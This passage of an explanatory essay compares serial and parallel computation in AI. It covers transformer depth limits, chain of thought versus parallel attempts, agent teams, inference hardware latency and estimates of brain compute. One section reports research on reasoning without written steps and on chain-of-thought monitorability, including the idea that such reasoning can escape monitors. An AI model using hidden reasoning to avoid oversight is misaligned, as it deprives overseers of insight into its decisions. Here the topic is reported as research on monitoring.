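2. It adds up each token's scores (*a* layers).
3. It uses the scores to weight the information from the other tokens (3 layers).
4. It adds up the weighted information (*a* layers).
5. It combines the result with what the token already had (3 layers).

The number *a* is fixed because gates of the majority type can add *n* short numbers in constant depth. For a transformer with *d* layers, the total is

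depth = 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*,

where the first 3 is for reading in the tokens. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. (A real chip adds numbers in pairs, so its depth does grow, but only by a few rounds each time the text doubles.)

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that the limit holds even if the number of bits used for arithmetic grows as a fixed power of the text's length. In one of Chiang's examples, a transformer can check in one pass that the brackets match in a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), but if TC0 differs from NC1, it cannot work out in general whether such a formula is true. If TC0 differs from P, it also cannot solve P-complete problems, such as deciding whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction.

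Eric Allender showed in 1999, without relying on any unproved assumption, that the most regular kind of TC0 circuit cannot compute the permanent. Chiang's proof puts transformers in that class. But serial computers probably can't compute the permanent efficiently either, so this limit is not an argument for serial hardware.

A transformer with 100 layers could presumably compute one row of Rule 110 per layer, or more if it used lookup tables to skip rows. Adding layers would let it reach later rows. The theorem applies to a model whose size stays fixed while the number of rows grows, and such a model must eventually fail unless TC0 equals P.

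Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general "parallelism tradeoff", in which any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They call the idea speculative, and add that such limits might even help a network learn by leaving it fewer possibilities to search. Mamba and its relatives fit the pattern, because the change that let their steps run in parallel also made those steps weaker. An older recurrent network can keep track of five cups being shuffled by updating their order after every shuffle. Mamba and its relatives cannot do this in one pass for arbitrarily long sequences, again if TC0 differs from NC1.

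Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested the difference on artificial tasks. In one, a network had to follow a program in which any line might jump ahead, so it had to work through the earlier lines to determine whether a later one would run. A single-layer recurrent network handled much longer chains than transformers or Mamba did. Keiblinger was arguing for a recurrent design and built these tasks to be serial, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often real work is serial in this way.

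The trade-off is also gradual. Tracking the cups through *n* shuffles takes only about log *n* rounds, because a machine can combine the shuffles in pairs. A transformer can do the same by repeating its layers about log *n* times. For a million shuffles, about 20 repeats would replace a million steps.

### Writing down the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Such a model can solve Rule 110 by writing out the rows. For each new cell, it has to find three cells in the previous row and apply one of eight rules, which it can easily do in one pass. The chain of dependent steps then gets longer as the model writes more text.

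*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers. During training, the model processes a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps, one per layer. Writing the same text takes 32,768 × 96 steps, or about 3.1 million. Two groups of researchers have proved that a fixed transformer can solve every problem in P if the number of tokens it writes may grow as a power of the problem's size.

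That proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The method also uses more passes than necessary. To reach a cell in row 1,000, the model writes about a million cells, one per pass. Only the rows have to be computed in order, so a model that wrote a whole row per pass would need about 1,000 passes.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems require more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. They compare an easy Sudoku, in which a player can fill in many squares independently, with a hard one in which each square depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra players speed up only the easy ones.

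They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. They hypothesise that this is true of predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making a series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The table gives their classification of AI methods, which assumes that TC differs from P.

| Method | Can it run in parallel? | Can it solve inherently serial problems? | Reason |
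|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network, transformer or Mamba, one pass | Yes | No | The number of layers is fixed |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes | Each step needs the previous summary |
| Network that repeats its layers | No | Yes | Harder problems can have more repeats |
| Transformer with chain of thought | No | Yes | Each token needs another pass |
| Diffusion model | Not yet | No, under certain conditions | A fixed number of rounds is enough |

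The last row is the surprising one because a diffusion model refines its answer over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that these rounds add only constant depth if the range of possible answers doesn't gain dimensions as the problem grows and the network is good at its training task, estimating how to remove noise. The error is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so some fixed number of rounds gives the right answer more than half the time, whatever the size of the problem. Running a constant-depth network a fixed number of times still takes only constant depth. A circuit can remove the remaining errors by running many copies with different random noise and taking a majority vote.

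The proof depends mainly on its condition about training. If a problem has one right answer, a network can accurately clean up a very noisy version of that answer only if it can almost work out the answer already. A constant-depth network could not do that on a truly serial problem, so the theorem would not apply. Liu and colleagues accept that a network not trained for the usual goal could in principle use the rounds to carry out any computation. They also note that diffusion models of language do about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. This fits their view, but it may only mean that the tests needed few steps.

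They also prove that rough answers can be as hard to parallelise as exact ones. In their example, a player chooses between a complicated circuit and a simple chain of gates, and the reward depends on the depth at which a gate in the chosen circuit outputs 1. If a player always chose nearly as well as possible, one could estimate the circuit's depth by offering chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 gates and so on, and noting where the choice switches. Theorists showed in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. If NC differs from P, every parallel method of choosing will therefore do badly in some of these games.

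Liu and colleagues want faster sequential processors that spend less time moving data. Heat has limited clock speeds for twenty years, so most of the gain would have to come from shorter delays between steps. Their example is the Cerebras CS-3, whose chip is the size of a silicon wafer and has very fast memory beside its processors. The chip is also massively parallel, with about 900,000 cores, so hardware can reduce latency without giving up parallelism.

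### How much of this applies to real problems?

The strength of the evidence varies widely among the four kinds of problem. Predicting many cellular automata is P-complete. For moving bodies, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can carry out any computation, so predicting them in general is as hard as predicting a computer. The theorem about decisions concerns specially constructed games. Liu and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that other decision problems behave the same way.

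They argue by analogy that mathematical questions are inherently serial. A school word problem describes quantities that depend on one another, much like the gates in an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. But the arithmetic version is hard to parallelize because its circuits can square a result again and again, so that the inputs are multiplied together an enormous number of times. School problems rarely do this, so the result that every VP circuit can be made shallow applies to them, and a parallel machine could do the sums in few rounds. If mathematics is inherently serial, the reason is more likely the search for the right approach than the arithmetic. Longer chains of thought raise scores on mathematics tests, but this shows only that today's models benefit from them, not that the problems must be solved serially.

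The theory also describes the worst case. A row of Rule 110 that starts with all 0s never changes, so predicting it takes no work. Practical problems may contain similar regularities or need only an approximate answer. An engineer who wants to know the pressure of a gas, for example, doesn't have to follow each molecule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that for the hardest problems, those beyond P, the total amount of work is a bigger obstacle than its depth.

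Even an inherently serial problem can keep a parallel machine busy. Moravec thought the Connection Machine did very well at cellular automata, among other jobs, because every processor has work to do in each round. A machine with a million processors can run an automaton a million cells wide as quickly as a single processor could run one cell. The extra processors allow a wider automaton, which is the kind of gain Gustafson described, but they don't make the 1,000th round finish any sooner.

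## When AI models reason, what do longer chains add that parallel attempts do not?

A longer chain of thought lets a model build each step on the results of earlier ones, while parallel attempts only give it more chances to be right. With the same amount of computation, longer chains usually do better on tasks with many dependent steps. Parallel attempts do better when some short attempts succeed and there is a way to identify them, such as a program that checks proofs. Long chains are slow on ordinary AI chips because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token.

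### The same tokens, spent two ways

Suppose a model with 80 layers is allowed 10,000 tokens to answer a question. In a single chain, the last token can depend on 10,000 passes through those layers, or 800,000 layers in a row. Ten separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each take about as much arithmetic, but none is more than 80,000 layers deep. If the attempts run in parallel, they finish in a tenth of the time.

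The ten attempts may give different answers, and the simplest way to choose is a majority vote. This helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong one. A reliable judge needs only one correct attempt. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

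chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5%, 50 attempts give a 92% chance.

A longer chain can do much better than many parallel attempts when each attempt has to stop before it has solved the problem. Suppose a maze has 20 forks in a row, each with one right path and one wrong one. A chain long enough to work out ten forks has to guess the other ten, and it guesses them all correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. A chain twice as long can work out all 20, so it replaces about a thousand short attempts. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones on some problems about whether a network of links connects two points. Their experiments with several language models supported the proof. They were looking for cases with a large gap, so their result doesn't show how common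 such cases are.

### Experiments at equal cost

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three sets of hard reasoning problems. They either had a model write several independent chains and took a vote on the answer, or had it write fewer chains that built on its earlier attempts. With the same number of tokens, building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of the configurations, with accuracy gains of up to 46.7%. *L1* (2025) also reports that voting was almost always worse than longer chains at the same token budget. But voting still improved some models by more than 10%, so it may be useful to someone who has compute to spare.

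*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on a task with very simple steps: looking up new numbers each turn and adding them to a running total. A mistake in one turn carried over into all the later ones. One version of the model answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had it answer each turn several times, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would, and took the most common answer. This vote helped a little, but far less than the chain of thought did.

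A long chain takes more computing than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, however, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its chain. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, these comparisons add about 9% to the arithmetic for a 10,000-token chain, but they nearly double the arithmetic for a 100,000-token chain. Experiments that match only the number of tokens therefore favour long chains somewhat.

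*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) makes this point about cost and also compares repeated revision with parallel attempts. The researchers tested two open reasoning models, QwQ and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1. They had each model either revise its answer 40 times or write ten independent solutions. For the same number of tokens, independent solutions raised the share of problems with at least one right answer much more than revision did.

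This experiment and Sharma and Chopra's measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right assumes that the right attempt can always be identified, whereas Sharma and Chopra scored the final answer. Revising a finished answer also differs from thinking longer before giving one, because a model confident in a wrong answer may just repeat it.

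Longer thinking can also stop helping. *s1* (2025) reports that forcing a model to continue whenever it tried to finish raised its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. A chain also has to fit within the longest text the model can handle. To go further, *s1* tested REBASE, which explores many partial solutions and spends more attempts on the promising ones. REBASE did better than one longer chain in the paper's comparison, but it is partly serial, since each good partial solution becomes the start of a longer one.

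### Where parallel search wins

Models can solve some problems that seem to need long reasoning without it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes models that skip their usual written thinking and go straight to a solution. The researchers generated many such solutions at once and selected one, for example by a vote or by the model's confidence in each. This beat a single attempt with full thinking and took much less time. The comparison favours parallel attempts because it measures how long the user waits, which is often what the user cares about, rather than the total computing used.

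In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model from DeepSeek try to fix 300 real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The researchers counted a fault as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new fault may not have tests that good, and would then have to find the working repair among hundreds of failures.

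A computer can reliably check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a developer can run thousands of attempts and keep whichever passes. But each attempt may still need a long chain of reasoning to reach a proof. Developers can combine the two methods by running many long chains at once, but they must then decide how to divide the computing between the length of the chains and their number.

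### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, and decides what to do next based on the results. Several agents can divide a job as processors divide a calculation and, like processors, they have to spend effort exchanging results.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task. It used nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers at the end. Other teams had a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves or did both. Each team as a whole had the same maximum number of reasoning rounds as the single agent. The table gives average success rates over all the models.

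| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. One agent could read about regulation, another search a company's official filings and a third look at its operations, while the coordinator combined what they found. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of rounds before it had made much progress on any of them.

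In the game Minecraft, a player makes objects by arranging materials according to a recipe. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team of agents split the task, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third had useful work, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The other agents used up the budget on messages.

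Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the difference in results to how much each step depends on the previous one. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. This may also explain some of the results, since the single agent did much better at Minecraft than at financial analysis, and so had less to gain from help there.

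A long chain of dependent steps explains why extra agents would not help, but not why they would do harm. A good coordinator could have given the whole job to one agent and scored about the same as a single agent. The teams scored lower because they divided the work anyway. Newer models may be better at recognising when to work alone. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each setting was tested on only 20 problems.

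Larger teams need more coordination. If every agent talks to every other, 8 agents form 28 pairs and 16 form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents used while building web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose, while the team's total kept increasing. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Token counts don't measure speed, though, so a company in a hurry might still prefer 16 agents if they finished sooner.

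### How much reasoning fits in one pass?

Models can also reason without writing anything down. The theory of shallow circuits limits what a fixed transformer can do in one pass as problems grow, but it does not settle how hard a problem of ordinary size the transformer can solve. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve some mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

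These times are estimates of difficulty and don't measure the model's serial depth. Forty minutes allows about 8,000 human decisions of 300 milliseconds each, while a model that answers in a few tokens makes far fewer forward passes. The model may recognise a method that the student has to search for, or consider several approaches at once. So a problem that takes a person thousands of consecutive steps doesn't necessarily require that many.

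The ability to reason without writing seems to come largely from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Researchers measure how well it predicts using perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. The blogger draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Some design changes also help. The same post mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once for each token, making each pass deeper without adding weights. If the report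 is right, part of Astra's lead could come from extra serial steps that it doesn't write down.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, give a method for calculating an upper limit on this depth for any neural network. They found that mixture-of-experts models probably have less of it than models that use all their weights for every token.

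*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to two related Google models with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The limit for Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time, is 21,235 operations in a row. This is much larger than its number of layers because each layer takes many operations. The limit for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, is 608,016, about 29 times as high, but it falls to 23,571 if people can read the drafts that pass from one round to the next. These are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of the available depth. Liu and colleagues' theorem about diffusion models suggests that, with ordinary training, most of the extra rounds may do little serial work.

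### Why each token takes so long

The chip has to read all the model's weights again for each new token. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that this makes memory the main limit.

Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on an NVIDIA H100 that reads 3.35 terabytes per second:

70 GB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds per token, or about 48 tokens per second.

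The arithmetic takes only about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. At 48 tokens per second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes three and a half minutes.

Batching lets the chip serve more people in that time, but it doesn't make any one chain faster, and it needs more memory. A transformer stores numbers for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 3.3 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens at two bytes per number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so after loading 70 gigabytes of weights it has room for only three such texts. Long chains of thought therefore take more time and also reduce the number of chains the chip can batch.

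Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs, makes a single chain faster because each GPU reads only its share of the weights. But the GPUs must exchange results about twice per layer, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and exchange. A model with 80 layers therefore needs at least 80 × 2 × 9 microseconds, or 1.4 milliseconds, for each token, however many GPUs share it. Eight GPUs would take about 4.1 milliseconds per token and 64 would take 1.8, so eight times as many GPUs would make the chain little more than twice as fast, as expected from Amdahl's law.

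Speculative decoding shortens the chain by guessing. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass, as it would when reading a question. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. Suppose the small model guesses four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being accepted if the ones before it were. On average, one pass of the large model then yields

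1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens.

If the small model has 1 gigabyte of weights, its four guesses take about 1.2 milliseconds, and the whole round takes 22 milliseconds. This generates about 150 tokens per second instead of 48. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output is statistically the same as if the large model had generated every token itself.

Speculative decoding works because many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase. When the next token depends on a difficult calculation, the small model will usually predict it incorrectly, and the large model has to take the steps in order. The method also relies on spare arithmetic capacity, so it helps less when a large batch already uses most of that capacity.

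The table assumes the 70-gigabyte model, one text and no other delays, so real systems would be slower.

| Hardware and method | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 21 ms | 48 |
| One H100 with speculative decoding | 6.6 ms | about 150 |
| Eight H100s | 4.1 ms | about 250 |
| Sixty-four H100s | 1.8 ms | about 570 |

### Chips built for short delays

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17 times. Their figures for the newest type of stacked memory imply about 16 terabytes per second for NVIDIA's Rubin. That would cut the time to read 70 gigabytes to about 4 milliseconds, still far longer than the arithmetic takes.

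Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, instead put large amounts of fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which its cores can together read at 21,000 terabytes per second. Two of these chips could hold the 70-gigabyte model. At that rate, each core can read all of its own memory in about 2 microseconds. If each of the 80 layers fills its own area of a wafer, a token has to pass through the areas in turn, which takes at least 170 microseconds and limits one text to about 6,000 tokens per second. Running the layers in sequence then limits speed more than the chip's total bandwidth does.

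In May 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens per second for a single user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras hardware, and 1,038 on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. At those speeds, a chain of a million tokens would take under 7 minutes on Cerebras and 16 on Blackwell. Cerebras was about 2.4 times as fast, but its advantage in memory bandwidth is far larger. GPUs can partly compensate for their lower bandwidth by splitting the model and guessing tokens, and faster memory doesn't reduce other delays.

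On-chip memory takes up much more silicon per byte than ordinary memory. One of Groq's original chips holds 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need over 300 of them. Ma and Patterson conclude that on-chip memory alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory. Ma and Patterson work at Google, which makes competing AI chips, but the number of Groq chips required supports their conclusion.

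Even so, large AI companies have decided the speed is worth paying for. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras over the following years, and in February it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips.

Ma and Patterson recommend other ways to reduce the delay. Manufacturers could stack processors on memory, which gives data a shorter path but makes the chips harder to cool. Since writing text needs little arithmetic, these processors could run at a lower clock speed to limit the heat. Stacks of flash memory could hold about ten times as much as today's memory stacks, so a model would need fewer chips and fewer messages between them. But flash takes microseconds to start a read and wears out when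 rewritten, so it suits a finished model's weights better than the constantly changing key-value cache.

Ma and Patterson also want networks designed for low latency. Training sends large amounts of data at once, whereas generating text sends many small messages, and each token has to wait for them. A network with more direct links would need fewer hops, even if it carried less data in total. They also suggest that a chip could use an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message, if the model's answers remained good enough.

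A far more extreme design would give every weight its own multiplier, so that no weight had to move. In a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a reader estimates that a model with 175 billion weights would need as many multipliers as 310,000 H100s contain. Signals would still have to pass through the layers in order and travel across the silicon. The reader expects companies to earn more from slower systems whose users share the hardware. A customer who wants one very long chain quickly has to pay for processors that other customers could have kept busy.

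## How much computing does a brain do?

Most estimates of the computing needed to do what a brain does fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Neurons don't carry out instructions, so researchers can't measure this figure directly. They count something else, such as synapses or the signals leaving the eye, and decide how many computer operations each one equals.

### Moravec's retina

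The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists knew roughly what it does and roboticists had written programs for similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the million nerve fibres that leave it. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so the retina's work comes to

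1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports/s × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions/s, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing per cubic centimetre, the whole brain needs

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions/s, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but the estimate is for efficient programs that do the combined job of a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

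Moravec's earlier figure was ten times lower. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) gives the same 10^9 for the retina, but notes that the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec used a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise between 1,000 and 100,000, which gave 10^13. The later figure is higher because Moravec stopped giving any weight to the number of neurons.

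Even the comparison by size is uncertain. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) reports that Moravec later gave the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, but that another estimate is 0.4 grams. With the heavier retina, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12 calculations per second.

Moravec offered two checks on the 1998 figure, and neither is strong. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

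The other check compares memory with speed. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. But Moravec points out that computers have that ratio because people buy machines that respond at a human pace.

### Should one count volume or neurons?

In the 1998 exchange with Hanson, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimised, nearly uniform and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. He also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons, which gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 if the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8.

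Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but using a smaller factor in this calculation lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 instructions per second. A cortical neuron might do more than a retinal one, which could still justify a higher figure.

Moravec used an evolutionary argument to defend estimating a brain's computing from its volume. Two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour whichever arrangement does more computing in the same space. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical but thought this could make the estimate either too high or too low. The retina may have evolved to do more computing for its volume because vision is so important, or less because light has to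 pass through it.

Sandberg's other estimate, of 10^16 operations per second, avoids the retina altogether:

1. The cortex has 30 billion cells in columns of about 100, which Sandberg rounds to 10^8 columns.
2. Each column connects to 1% of the others, or a million, which makes 10^14 links.
3. Each link carries 100 spikes per second, for a total of 10^16.
4. Each spike takes one instruction to process.

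The third step probably gives too high a figure. A column of 100 neurons with 10,000 connections each has a million connections, just enough for one synapse per link. Each link would then carry the spikes of a single neuron, and cortical neurons average less than one spike per second. Even at one per second, the total falls to 10^14, which is also Moravec's figure. Moravec himself made a different argument in reply, that only the final computation matters.

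### Counting spikes at synapses

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a simpler count in 1999, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, list among earlier estimates. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10^11 × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations/s.

In the Foresight Institute essay on human-equivalent processing power, Hall allows up to 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 spikes per second, which gives 10^17. He then lowers this to 10^16 because the brain doesn't operate at these maximum values.

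Carlsmith thinks 100 spikes per second is much too high an average. According to one study of the brain's energy supply, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's count falls from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He investigates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might need fewer.

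The report's main calculation is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes/s × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The low end allows one FLOP per spike, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high end allows 40 for how a synapse's effect builds up and fades, plus a margin for other complications. Deciding when each neuron fires takes another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, and Carlsmith's allowance for learning also goes up to 10^17. Adding the three would at most triple the total, which hardly matters in a range this wide.

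Instructions and FLOP are different units, but the difference doesn't matter much. Grace (2015) converts Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

A more important assumption is that a synapse needs no computation while it is silent. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. An ordinary GPU normally spends as much time on silent neurons as on active ones, so it may need far more operations than a chip that computes only when a spike arrives. Estimates of how much computing a brain does therefore depend partly on the machine that would replace it.

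### Are synapses the right thing to count?

Counting a machine's parts can greatly overestimate its computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of NVIDIA's V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock speed of about a gigahertz. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick would give 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip's actual maximum is about 10^14, or 200,000 times less, because a single arithmetic operation uses many transistors. The brain may likewise use many neurons to represent one quantity. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons sometimes varies in only about ten independent ways.

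The count could also be too low, because it includes only a simple addition at each synapse, and a neuron's branches may process signals before they reach the cell body. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Their network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, or 10^21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons, but a much smaller network may have been enough.

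Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger overall and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. That is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. These estimates are closer than one might expect from such different methods, partly by luck, because Kurzweil assumes a high firing rate that makes up for his low number of connections.

### Copying the brain in detail

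Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to emulate a brain, meaning to copy its internal workings one for one. The answer depends almost entirely on the level of detail:

| What the emulation copies | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of 100 million groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
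| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of a neuron | 10^25 |
| Movements of single molecules | 10^43 |

The figure for individual neurons seems to contain a slip. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second.

Leitl and Hanson were among the participants in a 2007 workshop on brain emulation. According to Carlsmith, an informal poll there favoured a level of detail between spikes and cell chemistry, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The participants were hardly a random sample of neuroscientists, and they were answering a different question from Moravec's. An emulation has to reproduce processes in the brain that another program could do with less computation or leave out. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computing AI needs, unless copying a brain turns out to be the only way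 to get the software.

### The retina again, with neural networks

Moravec's 100 instructions per report cover only edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear and adjusts to changes in light. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the retina's output more completely, and Carlsmith used two of these networks to redo the estimate.

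The first model, trained on salamander cells, needs about 10^7 FLOP/s for each fibre leaving the retina, and the second, trained on primate cells, needs about 10^8. Moravec had allowed 1,000 per fibre. For a million fibres, the newer models give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, as much as Moravec's estimates for the entire brain. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by weight, volume, energy use or the number of neurons or synapses gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

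Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, and caution is reasonable because predicting exactly when retinal cells fire may take far more computing than getting the useful information out of a picture. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the firing of 2,500 cells responding to a picture of 50 by 50 pixels. Another network, EfficientNet-B2, uses half as much computing to name the objects in ten much larger colour pictures every second.

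Another estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that matches people on a standard test of naming objects and needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to work at their pace of ten pictures a second. If this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and matching human vision in less tidy conditions would need a network 100 times as large, the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's other guesses for the task's share of the brain and the size of the network widen the range to 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

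Both numbers are little more than guesses. The first may not have a right answer, because the parts of the brain that handle vision also respond to movement and to where an animal thinks it is. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

### A limit from energy

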